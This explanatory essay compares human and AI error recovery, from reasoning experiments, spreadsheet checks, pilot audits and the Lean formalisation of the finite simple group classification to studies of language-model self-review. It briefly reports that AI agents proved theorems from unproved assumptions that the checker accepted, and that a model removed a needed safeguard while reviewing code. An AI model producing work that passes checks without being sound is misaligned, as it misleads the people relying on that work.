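People saw the problem twice in this experiment, and might have done better just for that reason. The experiment also could not show how much checking they had done when they first wrote their arguments. The second experiment, with 174 new people, addressed both limitations by first asking for a fast, intuitive answer to each problem. People then saw the problem again with a reminder of their answer, wrote an argument for it, and could change their answer. The switch came after this, on one problem, as before.

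Writing an argument changed little. The average score over the five problems was 2.9 both before and after people wrote their arguments. On the problem that the researchers were going to switch, 141 people kept their intuitive answer and 23 changed it. Of the people whose intuitive answer was wrong, 17% changed it, compared with 13% of those who were right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy on that problem fell from 63% to 57%.

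Trouche and colleagues later write that people rejected only 5% of their invalid answers. That figure appears to count only people who switched to the right answer, and the 17% to count everyone who changed a wrong answer. Each problem had five options, so a person could replace one wrong answer with another. Working back from the published percentages, about 60 people started with a wrong answer, about 10 of them changed it, and only about three changed it to the right one. Of the roughly 104 people who started with the right answer, about 13 gave it up. Accuracy fell because the recovery rate was only about 5%, while the damage rate was about 13%.

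The switch came next, and this time 46% of people said they had noticed it. The 86 people in the main analysis rejected their own argument 58% of the time, with a rate of 69% when it supported a wrong answer and 43% when it supported a right one. The share with the right answer rose from 43% to 64%. Repetition can't explain the improvement, because seeing the problem again had not helped these people while they were defending their own answer.

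The trick showed people who had been wrong the right answer, labelled as their own, so they only had to keep it, not find it. The result therefore doesn't show that people can correct two thirds of their errors just by imagining that someone else made them. But in both experiments, people rejected the stranger's bad arguments more often than the good ones. People tend to stick with what they take to be their own answer, which could explain why they rejected many of the arguments, but not why they rejected bad ones more often than good ones. That difference is the real evidence that they could judge the arguments and had not done so when they wrote them.

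The exclusion of people who noticed the switch is a bigger worry. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine piece about the paper, points out that these people tended to have done well on the logic problems. In the second experiment, 61% of people with the right answer said they had noticed, against 30% of those with a wrong one. Perhaps those who missed the switch were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. They may not have missed it completely, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can register a swap without reporting it. The results therefore describe about half of the people tested, and probably the less careful half. Still, less careful people make most of the uncorrected errors, and language models similarly tend to find more errors in text attributed to someone else.

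### Reasoning as a way to persuade

Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers behind the switching experiments, had already proposed a theory that predicts their result. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to persuade others and evaluate other people's arguments. By reasoning they mean consciously considering reasons for a conclusion, not the automatic inferences people make all the time.

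Their argument starts from communication. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest. Listeners protect themselves by judging how far to trust the speaker and by checking what they hear against what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still convince them by offering premises they accept and showing that the conclusion follows. The ability to produce and evaluate arguments benefits both speaker and listener and makes communication more reliable.

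On this theory, it makes sense for people to be lenient towards their own arguments and strict with other people's. Trouche and colleagues explain that a speaker saves effort by opening with a fairly weak argument, because a listener who isn't convinced will say what is wrong with it and the speaker can then improve it. A listener who is equally lenient may end up believing something false. A person reasoning alone therefore has the speaker's low standards and nobody to object. Mercier and Sperber conclude that people who reason about their intuitions tend to rationalise them rather than correct them, and they note that reasoning can introduce mistakes of its own.

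The theory also predicts that people will do better when they argue with one another. Trouche and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people accepted good arguments for the right answer to problems like those in the cognitive reflection test. If most correction happens through argument, much of human reliability comes from external feedback, and someone who works alone on a hard problem lacks the usual safeguard.

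The psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011), replying to the theory in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agrees that people do fairly badly on reasoning tasks and often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition. He also accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument. But he holds that people have since also used it for reflective thinking and for decisions with serious consequences, so its origin does not determine what it can do now.

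Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuitive mistake. They compare it to the human foot, which people can run on although it is better adapted to walking. So the disagreement is partly about how often a person thinking alone improves an answer, and the experiments differ on that. Franiatte and colleagues' participants, working alone, corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one, which favours Evans. In the second switching experiment, people changed about four right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer they corrected.

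The instructions may account for some of this contrast. Franiatte and colleagues told people to reflect and give a final answer, whereas Trouche and colleagues told people to write an argument for the answer they had already given. People who are trying to justify an answer are less likely to rework the problem. But the two studies also used different problems, and only Franiatte and colleagues put people under time pressure and a memory load for the first answer, which led to more mistakes that were easy to correct.

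## Professionals who check long pieces of work

The volunteers in the reasoning experiments had a few minutes per problem and no practice in checking. Accountants, pilots and mathematicians have training, far more time, and colleagues who look for the mistakes they miss. Their record reflects both their own checking and their colleagues', and only some studies separate the two.

### Eight errors in a spreadsheet

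In code inspection, programmers read a colleague's program line by line before anyone relies on it. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), the information-systems researcher Raymond Panko tried the method on a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Sixty students inspected it alone, then again in groups of three. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors, while the groups reported 83%.

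The whole gain came from pooling errors that members had already found alone. No group found a new one, and one group lost an error that a member had found. If all eight errors had been equally hard to spot, three students would all have missed a given error about 5% of the time (0.37³), and the groups would have reported 95%. They fell 12 points short of that, which suggests that almost all the students missed the same few errors. The groups still helped most with the difficult errors, since most students had already found the easy ones.

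Expertise seems to improve error detection less than one would expect. Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, reviews an experiment in which certified public accountants found only slightly more planted errors than other people did. Experienced spreadsheet developers worked faster than novices but found almost exactly the same share of errors. Software inspectors working alone catch about 40% of the defects in a program, and people looking for spelling errors catch 75–90%.

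Time spent checking matters more. Panko made his 60 students work for 45 minutes, even if they wanted to leave early. He let another group stop when they felt they had done all they could, and they stopped after 32 minutes on average, having found 52% of the errors. They felt finished too soon, just as people can feel too soon that an answer is right.

These inspectors knew they were looking for errors, and the errors were somebody else's. Both facts probably made the job easier than checking one's own work in an office. According to Panko, office workers are overconfident about their spreadsheets and rarely test them thoroughly. Inspections of more than 80 spreadsheets in real use found errors in 94% of them. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because small error rates add up over a long piece of work. Panko puts the rate at 2–5% of formulas. Even at 2%, a spreadsheet with 100 separate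 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. These figures also leave out the slips that builders caught as they worked, which may run to dozens per spreadsheet.

### Sixty flights and 899 deviations

Airlines build checking into the job. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and both work through checklists. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on a scheduled flight and records their errors and what they do about them. The airline promises confidentiality, because pilots who feared for their jobs would be on their best behavior, which researchers call an "angel performance".

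*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarises observations from 4,532 flights at 25 airlines. The observers recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight. The crews either didn't detect or didn't respond to about 45% of them. About 25% of all errors led to another error or put the aircraft in a state that reduced its safety margin. So at least 20% of all errors went uncorrected and had no such consequence. Part of the safety of flying comes from slack, which lets a crew miss some errors without harm.

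The 45% includes both errors that pilots missed and errors that they noticed but did not correct. An article by the Flight Safety Foundation on a later archive of more than 20,000 observations describes deliberate departures from procedure as common. In the older archive, aircraft came in to land outside the limits for a stable approach on 5% of flights, and the crew broke off the landing in only 5% of those cases. Merritt and Klinect write that the other crews knew they were outside the limits and continued.

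Benjamin Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, and Key Dismukes, a retired NASA scientist, recorded 899 deviations from procedure on 60 flights at three airlines, or about 15 per flight (*Designing a Better Error Trap*, 2010). The crews caught and corrected 18% of them.

| What the deviation concerned | Number | Share the crew caught |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 14.4% |
| Monitoring the flight and each other | 391 | 5.6% |
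| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35.4% |

The overall figure probably understates how well crews handle errors that matter. It includes 137 cases in which a pilot skipped or delayed a routine call 1,000 feet before reaching an assigned altitude, sometimes perhaps on purpose to do something more urgent. Crews caught slightly more than half of the 62 wrong system settings.

The table also shows that nearly two thirds of the deviations were lapses in the checking itself, and that crews caught very few of these. One captain answered "Closed" to the checklist item on doors while looking down at his flight bag, but the first officer noticed that the cargo door was open. Another captain looked at a switch that was off and answered "On". On one flight the first officer entered a heading with two digits swapped, and the captain, busy steering onto the runway, didn't check it. Neither pilot caught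 the error, and the observer had to speak up.

Rank made a difference too. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of those captains made. The observers couldn't tell whether a silent first officer had missed the deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. Earlier studies of simulator sessions and accidents found a similar gap, which probably isn't just because first officers notice less.

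The kinds of errors the crews caught fit the distinction that the psychologist James Reason drew in *Human Error* (1990) between slips, which are errors of execution, and mistakes, which are errors of judgment. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason calls mistakes "much harder to detect" and says they can go unnoticed for long periods. *Human Error Types*, an online research summary, reports that people detect 75–95% of their own errors in practised, routine actions, and 86% on average. That is almost exactly what Dali and colleagues measured in their colour-word task.

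Pilots likewise caught most wrong entries on the autopilot's control panel but rarely caught failures to plan ahead. In one case, controllers reported only fair braking on the runway, and the crew neither commented nor recalculated their landing distance. Unlike a wrong entry, a missed calculation doesn't show on a display.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

Mathematicians can check one another's work for decades, and they care more than most people about every step. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a structure called a group. Mathematicians build all finite groups from simple groups, much as they build whole numbers from primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of these building blocks, and the proof that none is missing runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people.

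Daniel Gorenstein, who oversaw the programme to classify the finite simple groups, wrote that mathematicians had completed it in February 1981, but the proof was still incomplete. According to Plus Magazine, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed seven years and two books to resolve the largest of the problems that later emerged. The books, published in 2004, total 1,221 pages. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, wrote that nobody can set down a very long and complicated argument without error, and asked whether such a proof is really a proof. David Goldschmidt, another contributor to the classification, told Science that review by referees breaks down when a paper reaches hundreds or thousands of pages.

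In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the whole proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's mathematicians and engineers, wrote it in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the problems they found in the published arguments as minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, puts the number of problems in the hundreds. Axiom lists 34 departures from the published record that it had to resolve.

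Two of the 34 show that expert work can contain substantive errors. One was in Aschbacher and Smith's own books, the 2004 repair. According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, a lemma there stated that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 but would have to be 2 for the equation to hold. Replacing the equality with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equality, so Axiom had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

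The other was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains the term. An involution is an element *t* that undoes itself, like a half-turn of the cube, and its centraliser *C*(*t*) consists of the elements that give the same result whether they come before or after *t*. Write *O*(*G*) for the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements, a normal subgroup being one by which mathematicians can divide the group. Then *G* is unbalanced if, for some involution *t*,

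*O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*).

The theorem classifies the groups for which this happens. Walter assumed that a certain operation on members of a particular family of simple groups always produces another member. The agents found that applying it to PSL₂(49), which is in the family, produces PSL₂(7), which Walter had excluded. These groups are small, with 58,800 and 168 elements, while the largest of the exceptional groups on the list has about 8 × 10⁵³.

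A key theorem rested on a false step for 40 years, though both the theorem and the classification are true. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the experts whose work the classification rests on. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another proof, which the agents completed by proving a new theorem. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter proof that used only methods from the original and didn't need the new theorem.

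So the means of repair had been in print for ten years before Walter made the error. Results may survive faults in their proofs partly because specialists know a subject through many connected results and can often find another route when one step fails. But that is an inference from a handful of cases, and it doesn't yield a recovery rate. Thirty-four departures in 15,000 pages is an impressive rate of about one every 440 pages, but nobody knows how many errors the authors and their referees caught before publication.

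The errors may have lasted because of how experts read. The Chinese science journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a separate project at Tsinghua University that translated four theorems from the classification into Lean. Authors leave out conditions they have already stated, and human readers supply them. Readers also skip over misprints or correct them in their heads. This is sensible when the author is right, but a reader used to filling gaps can also fill in a step that the proof lacks.

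Some faulty results cannot be rescued. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, had to add a warning to one of his papers that the mathematician Carlos Simpson had shown its main theorem to be false. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* reports that the error was confirmed a quarter of a century after it was made. According to 虎嗅网, the counterexample had been available since 1998, and Voevodsky accepted it in 2013. He came to distrust human checking of complicated proofs and turned to computer checkers.

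### A person who recovers and a system that recovers

A typist who feels a wrong key and fixes it detects, locates and repairs the error alone. In Walter's case, the agents detected and located the error, then repaired it using an approach suggested by Solomon's old theory, with Lean checking each step. Walter had no part in this, so his case shows that a system of colleagues, instruments and procedures can recover from one member's mistake, but not that a person can recover from their own, as the typist does.

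Such a system can be much more reliable than anyone in it. Panko reports that programs typically contain errors in 2–5% of their lines before testing and in 0.1–0.3% after several rounds. A single round of inspection removes 60–80% of errors. Three rounds that each removed 60% would cut an error rate of 3% to 0.19%, so mediocre checkers can produce good software by checking repeatedly. In a sample of 84 software projects, testing took 27–34% of all resources, and the people involved always considered this too little.

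The arithmetic holds only if the checkers don't all miss the same things, and Panko's groups show that they sometimes do. It also assumes that a checker who notices something speaks up and is understood. In August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca in Cyprus with its pressurisation selector on the wrong setting, where maintenance staff had left it. According to Berman and Dismukes, the pilots missed the setting in their checks and probably mistook the horn that warns of thin air for the takeoff warning, which uses the same horn. Both pilots lost consciousness, and the aircraft flew on until its fuel ran out. The instrument had detected the problem, but the pilots didn't locate it in time.

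Organizations can also learn from errors in ways that individuals often don't. People who press a wrong key are seldom more accurate on the next attempt. Continental Airlines audited its flights in 1996 and went over the findings with its pilots in a one-day course, so that they could learn from mistakes made mostly by others. After a second audit in 2000, its director of safety reported 70% fewer landing approaches outside the limits. That is the company's own account, and other things may have changed in those four years.

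Interviews for an Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) study of error management suggest how the two kinds of recovery mix in practice. The study lists nine components of error detection. One is monitoring oneself, and others include cross-checking the rest of the crew, knowing them well and expecting errors to happen. A pilot's skill at recovering from errors is partly skill at working with the other pilot.

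Axiom's agents also needed a system around them. Early in the project, they kept proving theorems using unproved assumptions. Lean accepted the proofs because each followed from its assumptions, and the company had to delete tens of thousands of lines.

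## Language models asked to review their own answers

Axiom's agents had Lean to reject faulty steps. Most people who use a language model have no such checker, and the natural substitute is to ask the model to review its own answer. In 2023 this seemed to work. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues reported that self-review raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on school arithmetic and about 15 on common-sense questions.

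### The answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated the source of such gains in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 with three prompts. They asked the model a question, told it to review its answer and find problems with it, then told it to answer again in light of those problems. Each model reviewed its answer up to twice.

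Kim and colleagues checked each attempt against the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues got similar improvements with the same method. When they removed the answer key, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell.

| Model and questions | No review | One review | Two reviews | Reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
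| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions of each kind, and GPT-4 answered a sample of 200. Llama 2 did even worse, with its accuracy on arithmetic falling from 62% to 36.5%.

With the answer key, the model was asked to find problems only in its wrong answers, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The common-sense questions were also multiple choice, so a model could often get them right just by switching to another option when its first choice was wrong.

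Two examples show how GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without the key. In the first, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of the 16 friends she invited, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends, then also multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, and got nine bags and $18. On review it counted the absences only once and got the right answer, 12 bags and $24. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. On review it reported a nonexistent mistake in that calculation and switched to a wrong answer.

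In both cases, the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to find problems, and it reported one. Milder prompts lowered scores less, but none that Huang and colleagues tried raised them. On arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by half a point even with the best prompt.

Huang and colleagues found two more ways in which earlier work had made self-review look better than it was. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words, but only the review instructions made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without review and 75.1% after it. Other researchers had several copies of a model debate by criticising one another's answers. This does help, but so does asking the model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. With nine answers per problem, debate scored 83.0% on arithmetic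 and taking the most common answer scored 88.2%.

### Tasks that are easy to check

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2024 and found the same faults in many studies. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give. If a model can search the web only during the review, for example, researchers can't tell whether the reviewing or the searching helped. Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model successfully corrected its answers on general tasks under fair conditions, using only its own feedback.

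They made an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For example, producing a good list of politicians born in New York is hard, but the model can check each name separately. Another example is the puzzle of combining four whole numbers to make 24, where a proposed solution is easy to check. Self-correction also worked when models had reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program, or had been trained extensively to correct themselves.

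Even reliable feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will correct its errors. *CCTU* (2026) tests how well models use software tools under complicated rules. After detailed feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors on the test, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could correct their own answers without outside help on tasks where answers are easy to check. The clearest case was satisfiability, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. All five models improved, with accuracy rising from 61% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The published breakdown implies that the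 models corrected between half and all of their errors. Four of them changed fewer than 1% of their right answers to wrong ones, and the fifth, Mistral Large, changed 6%.

On a set of hard reasoning questions, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each type of question was to check, and review tended to help more on the types rated easier (a correlation of 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue and there is no single correct answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

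The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too strong as a general claim about current models. Their result fits questions where checking an answer means redoing most of the work.

### Finding the faulty step

Tasks are easy to check when a mistake shows up on its own, but in a long chain of reasoning somebody has to find it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 and identified the first wrong step in each. People without special expertise did this for four of the five kinds of task, and they almost always agreed.

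A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still reach the correct answer. When PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order, its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but the final list included the word and was correct.

Five models had to name the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 53% correct. Asking about each step separately helped the models find errors but made them worse at recognising correct reasoning, probably because each extra question was another chance to wrongly report an error.

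Next, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the error was. The model went back to that step, wrote a different one and continued. Depending on the task, this corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5–22% when the researchers pointed to a random step. PaLM 2 could therefore repair errors that it could not have located. It also lost up to 11% of the answers it had got right, because it reworked faulty steps, like the one in the word list, that had not affected the answer.

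Samanta and colleagues remark that the repair is perhaps unsurprising, because continuing from sound reasoning takes only the abilities the model used the first time. Finding the place to restart is harder. They tested eight openly available models, with between 3 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and compared ordinary running text with reasoning in separate, complete steps. When a model located an error, it went back far enough to remove the first mistake only 30–45% of the time in running text, but 60–80% of the time with separate steps. Restarts from error-free reasoning were two to four times as likely to succeed as restarts that kept a mistake.

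The standard for identifying the first mistake was the judgment of three stronger models, and all three agreed in only 51% of cases. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the comparison between the two formats should be more reliable.

Giving a model the wrong location for an error can make it less likely to fix the error than giving it no location. Li had models identify the faulty step themselves before correcting it. GPT-3.5 then repaired 15% of its errors, down from 27% without a location, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 13%, down from 29%. Li writes that these hints hurt every model, but the third model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired 8 of 30 errors with them, up from 5.

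*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' work, even when given a correct solution. By late 2026 the best models were much better at locating errors. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for the errors in other models' failed solutions without seeing the right answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the errors it reported and confirmed 42, or about 90% when weighted to match the full collection. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged about 85% of the proposed repairs valid. These figures rely on one model's judgment of another, and they don't show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed. GPT-6 Astra also knew that every solution was wrong, so it didn't have to decide whether a solution contained an error. The solutions were also written by other models, and models tend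 to find more errors in others' text than in their own.

### How much damage a review can afford

With *a*, *r* and *d* again standing for first-pass accuracy, recovery rate and damage rate, an unaided review changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*.

Review leaves accuracy unchanged when *d* = (1 − *a*)*r*/*a*, and any higher damage rate makes it harmful. In Li's results, DeepSeek-Chat solved 470 of 500 problems (*a* = 0.94) and repaired 5 of its 30 errors (*r* = 0.167). If it reviewed all 500 answers, it would lose accuracy if it spoiled more than 5 of the 470 right ones, or about 1.1%. GPT-3.5 solved 332 (*a* = 0.66) and repaired 45 of its 168 errors (*r* = 0.268), so it could spoil up to 45 right answers, or about 14%, without losing accuracy. Li didn't measure the damage rate, so it is unknown whether either model exceeded its limit.

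The same condition can be turned round. For given values of *r* and *d*, a review helps only if first-pass accuracy is below

*r*/(*r* + *d*).

The table applies this to cases for which both rates are available.

| Who reviewed what | First-pass accuracy | Recovery rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic (Zhang) | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
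| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions (Zhang) | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graduate science (Tie and colleagues) | 32% | 32% | 8% | 80% | about +19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual questions (Tie and colleagues) | 88% | 52% | 7% | 89% | about 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning (Stav and colleagues) | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% | +1.4 |
| People, reasoning problems (Franiatte and colleagues, before training) | 38% | 31% | 15% | 67% | +14 |

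The first two rows come from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Both Llama models corrected 35% of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger. But it had few right answers to begin with, so it still gained 25 points, while the larger lost one.

The smaller model scored 17% in Zhang's test, but *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 82% for the same Llama model on a sample from the same set of arithmetic problems. Its first answers in Zhang's test were evidently far from its best, so its gain may have come mostly from the review giving it a proper first attempt. Kamoi and colleagues call this kind of comparison unfair.

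Tie and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 41% of its errors overall and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones when it wrote questions to check particular claims and then answered them. They describe this as high correction with little misjudgment. But combining those rates with the model's ordinary scores suggests that nearly all the benefit was on graduate science questions, which it mostly got wrong at first. On the factual questions, where it was already right 88% of the time, correcting 52% of its errors brought almost no benefit.

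People's results fall well within the range of the models in the table, though the people worked on different problems and deliberately rushed their first answers.

Zhang tested 29 openly available models. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried five review instructions on 11 models. Some urged the models to keep their answers, others urged them to change their answers, and one was neutral. Average accuracy on the reading questions fell under all five, but least under the neutral instruction. Urging the models to change their answers increased new errors more than corrections.

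In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models improved 233 answers on review and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, it had criticised the answer for a fault it didn't have. Scores fell most on easy questions (2.6 points) and least on hard ones (1.1 points), as the formula would predict.

Stricter checking alone doesn't solve this. When Samanta and colleagues removed the outside judge, their models changed 10.9% of right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of wrong answers. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only for a model that was right less than 36% of the time. They then had each model check its answer nine times and start again only if all nine checks found fault. With this rule, the models changed only 6.0% of right answers to wrong ones, but they also corrected only 3.5% of wrong answers.

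Samanta and colleagues did get better results by having the system return to its first answer whenever a model judged its answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, or used up its attempts without reaching an answer it accepted. Before this change, 51% of the answers that were initially right in the first kind of case, and 77% in the second, had ended up wrong. With the new rule, the system corrected more answers than it spoiled, and seven of the eight models did better than with two established methods of self-review.

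Zhang used a small program to predict from a model's first answer whether a review would be worthwhile. One model's accuracy on the reading questions fell from 81% to 72% when it reviewed every answer, but rose to 86% when it reviewed only the answers the program selected. On the cause-and-effect questions, another model stayed at 56% with the program, when reviewing every answer would have raised it to 84%. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

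### The errors that a better model has left

In Li's study, DeepSeek-Chat, the best of the three models, repaired the smallest share of its errors, 17% compared with 27% and 29% for the other two. The gap widened when Li let the models check and solve again over three rounds, to 20% compared with 68% and 61%. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, while 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's were misreadings of the problem or faulty logic.

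A stronger model can repair a smaller share of its errors than a weaker one without being any worse at checking. This is a selection effect, because the stronger model has already avoided most of the errors that are easy to fix. Suppose two models each repair 40% of their slips and 10% of their misunderstandings. On 1,000 problems, the weaker model makes 300 slips and 100 misunderstandings and repairs 130 of the 400, or about 33%. The stronger model makes 10 slips and 50 misunderstandings and repairs 9 of the 60, or 15%. People also correct a wrong keypress more often than a misunderstood rule.

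The evidence for the effect is weaker than the argument for it. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true recovery rate on a single review could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes both of the other models' rates. The models also classified their own errors and may have misunderstood them. The three-round difference is too large to be chance, but those rounds also started only from wrong answers.

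In Stav and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9% of its errors on open-ended reasoning questions, while four weaker models corrected 14–24%, as the selection effect predicts. But Gemini 3 Pro corrected 25% of its errors on multiple-choice reasoning questions, near the top of the range, and all of its errors on satisfiability. A strong model's remaining errors are apparently hard for it to correct when it has misunderstood something, but not when it can simply test the answer.

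Another way to see whether an error is a slip is to ask the same question again. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this with the American law-school admission test, taking the most common of five answers. On a 77-question test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got two questions wrong, and voting helped neither model. The paper concludes that the best models' errors are "deterministic", but its results on a larger set of 1,037 questions suggest otherwise. GPT-5 got about 28 of those wrong at the first attempt, and voting corrected 18 without making any right answer wrong. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, but voting corrected about 64% of the errors, which means that many of them were slips.

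*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also combines reviewing with voting. A model reviews several separate attempts and then takes a vote, so changing a correct answer to a wrong one in a single attempt need not affect the result.

### Newer models

Reviewing their own answers without help harms models from the past year or so much less than it harmed GPT-3.5, but often improves them little. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had two OpenAI models answer a set of questions and then revise their answers, five times over. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini. The paper's explanation is that the models write a new answer under the influence of the first instead of really examining the first. The drops are about as large as the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that the review had no effect on accuracy.

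In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), two models reviewed their own programs, with opposite outcomes. GPT-5.5 had left errors that it could catch on a second reading, while Claude Opus 4.7 had left few. This is probably because Opus 4.7 did more checking before it answered, since it spent 86 seconds on each task and GPT-5.5 spent 39. Corrections that a model makes before it answers don't count towards its recovery rate on review, just as people's unspoken second thoughts don't count towards theirs. Both models also broke working programs. For example, GPT-5.5 removed a safeguard that one program needed in an unusual case.

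The request itself may cause part of the damage, because people often ask for a review after spotting a mistake. *Certainty robustness* (2026) followed each answer with the question "Are you sure?" One model went from 169 right answers to 174, correcting seven wrong answers and changing two right ones to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. A third model fell from 133 to 67, apparently because it treated any expression of doubt as a sign that it was wrong.

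The best result comes from *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), in which agents on simulated retail tasks had to judge whether they could do what was asked. After one neutral challenge, they corrected 58% of their wrong judgments and changed 2.5% of their right ones to wrong. At those rates, a challenge would improve the accuracy of any agent that was right less than 96% of the time. But the agents could gather new evidence between the first judgment and the second, which a model rereading its own text cannot do.

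## The same error attributed to the model or to someone else

If a model finds more errors in other models' text than in its own, it may judge its own text more leniently, or the errors in the other text may be easier to find. Researchers can separate these explanations by showing a model the same error twice, once as its own and once as someone else's.

A chat model treats a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. It replies by continuing this text, so an experimenter who controls the text can write the opening of the reply, and the model continues as if the words were its own.

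### One error in two places

Tsui built Self-Correction Bench on this method. In the simplest case, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the statement "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model can continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model told the user that 3 was wrong and explained addition at some length, but when the error opened its own reply, it added nothing.

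Write *P*(own) for the share of items on which a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and *P*(user) for the share when the error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − *P*(own)/*P*(user).

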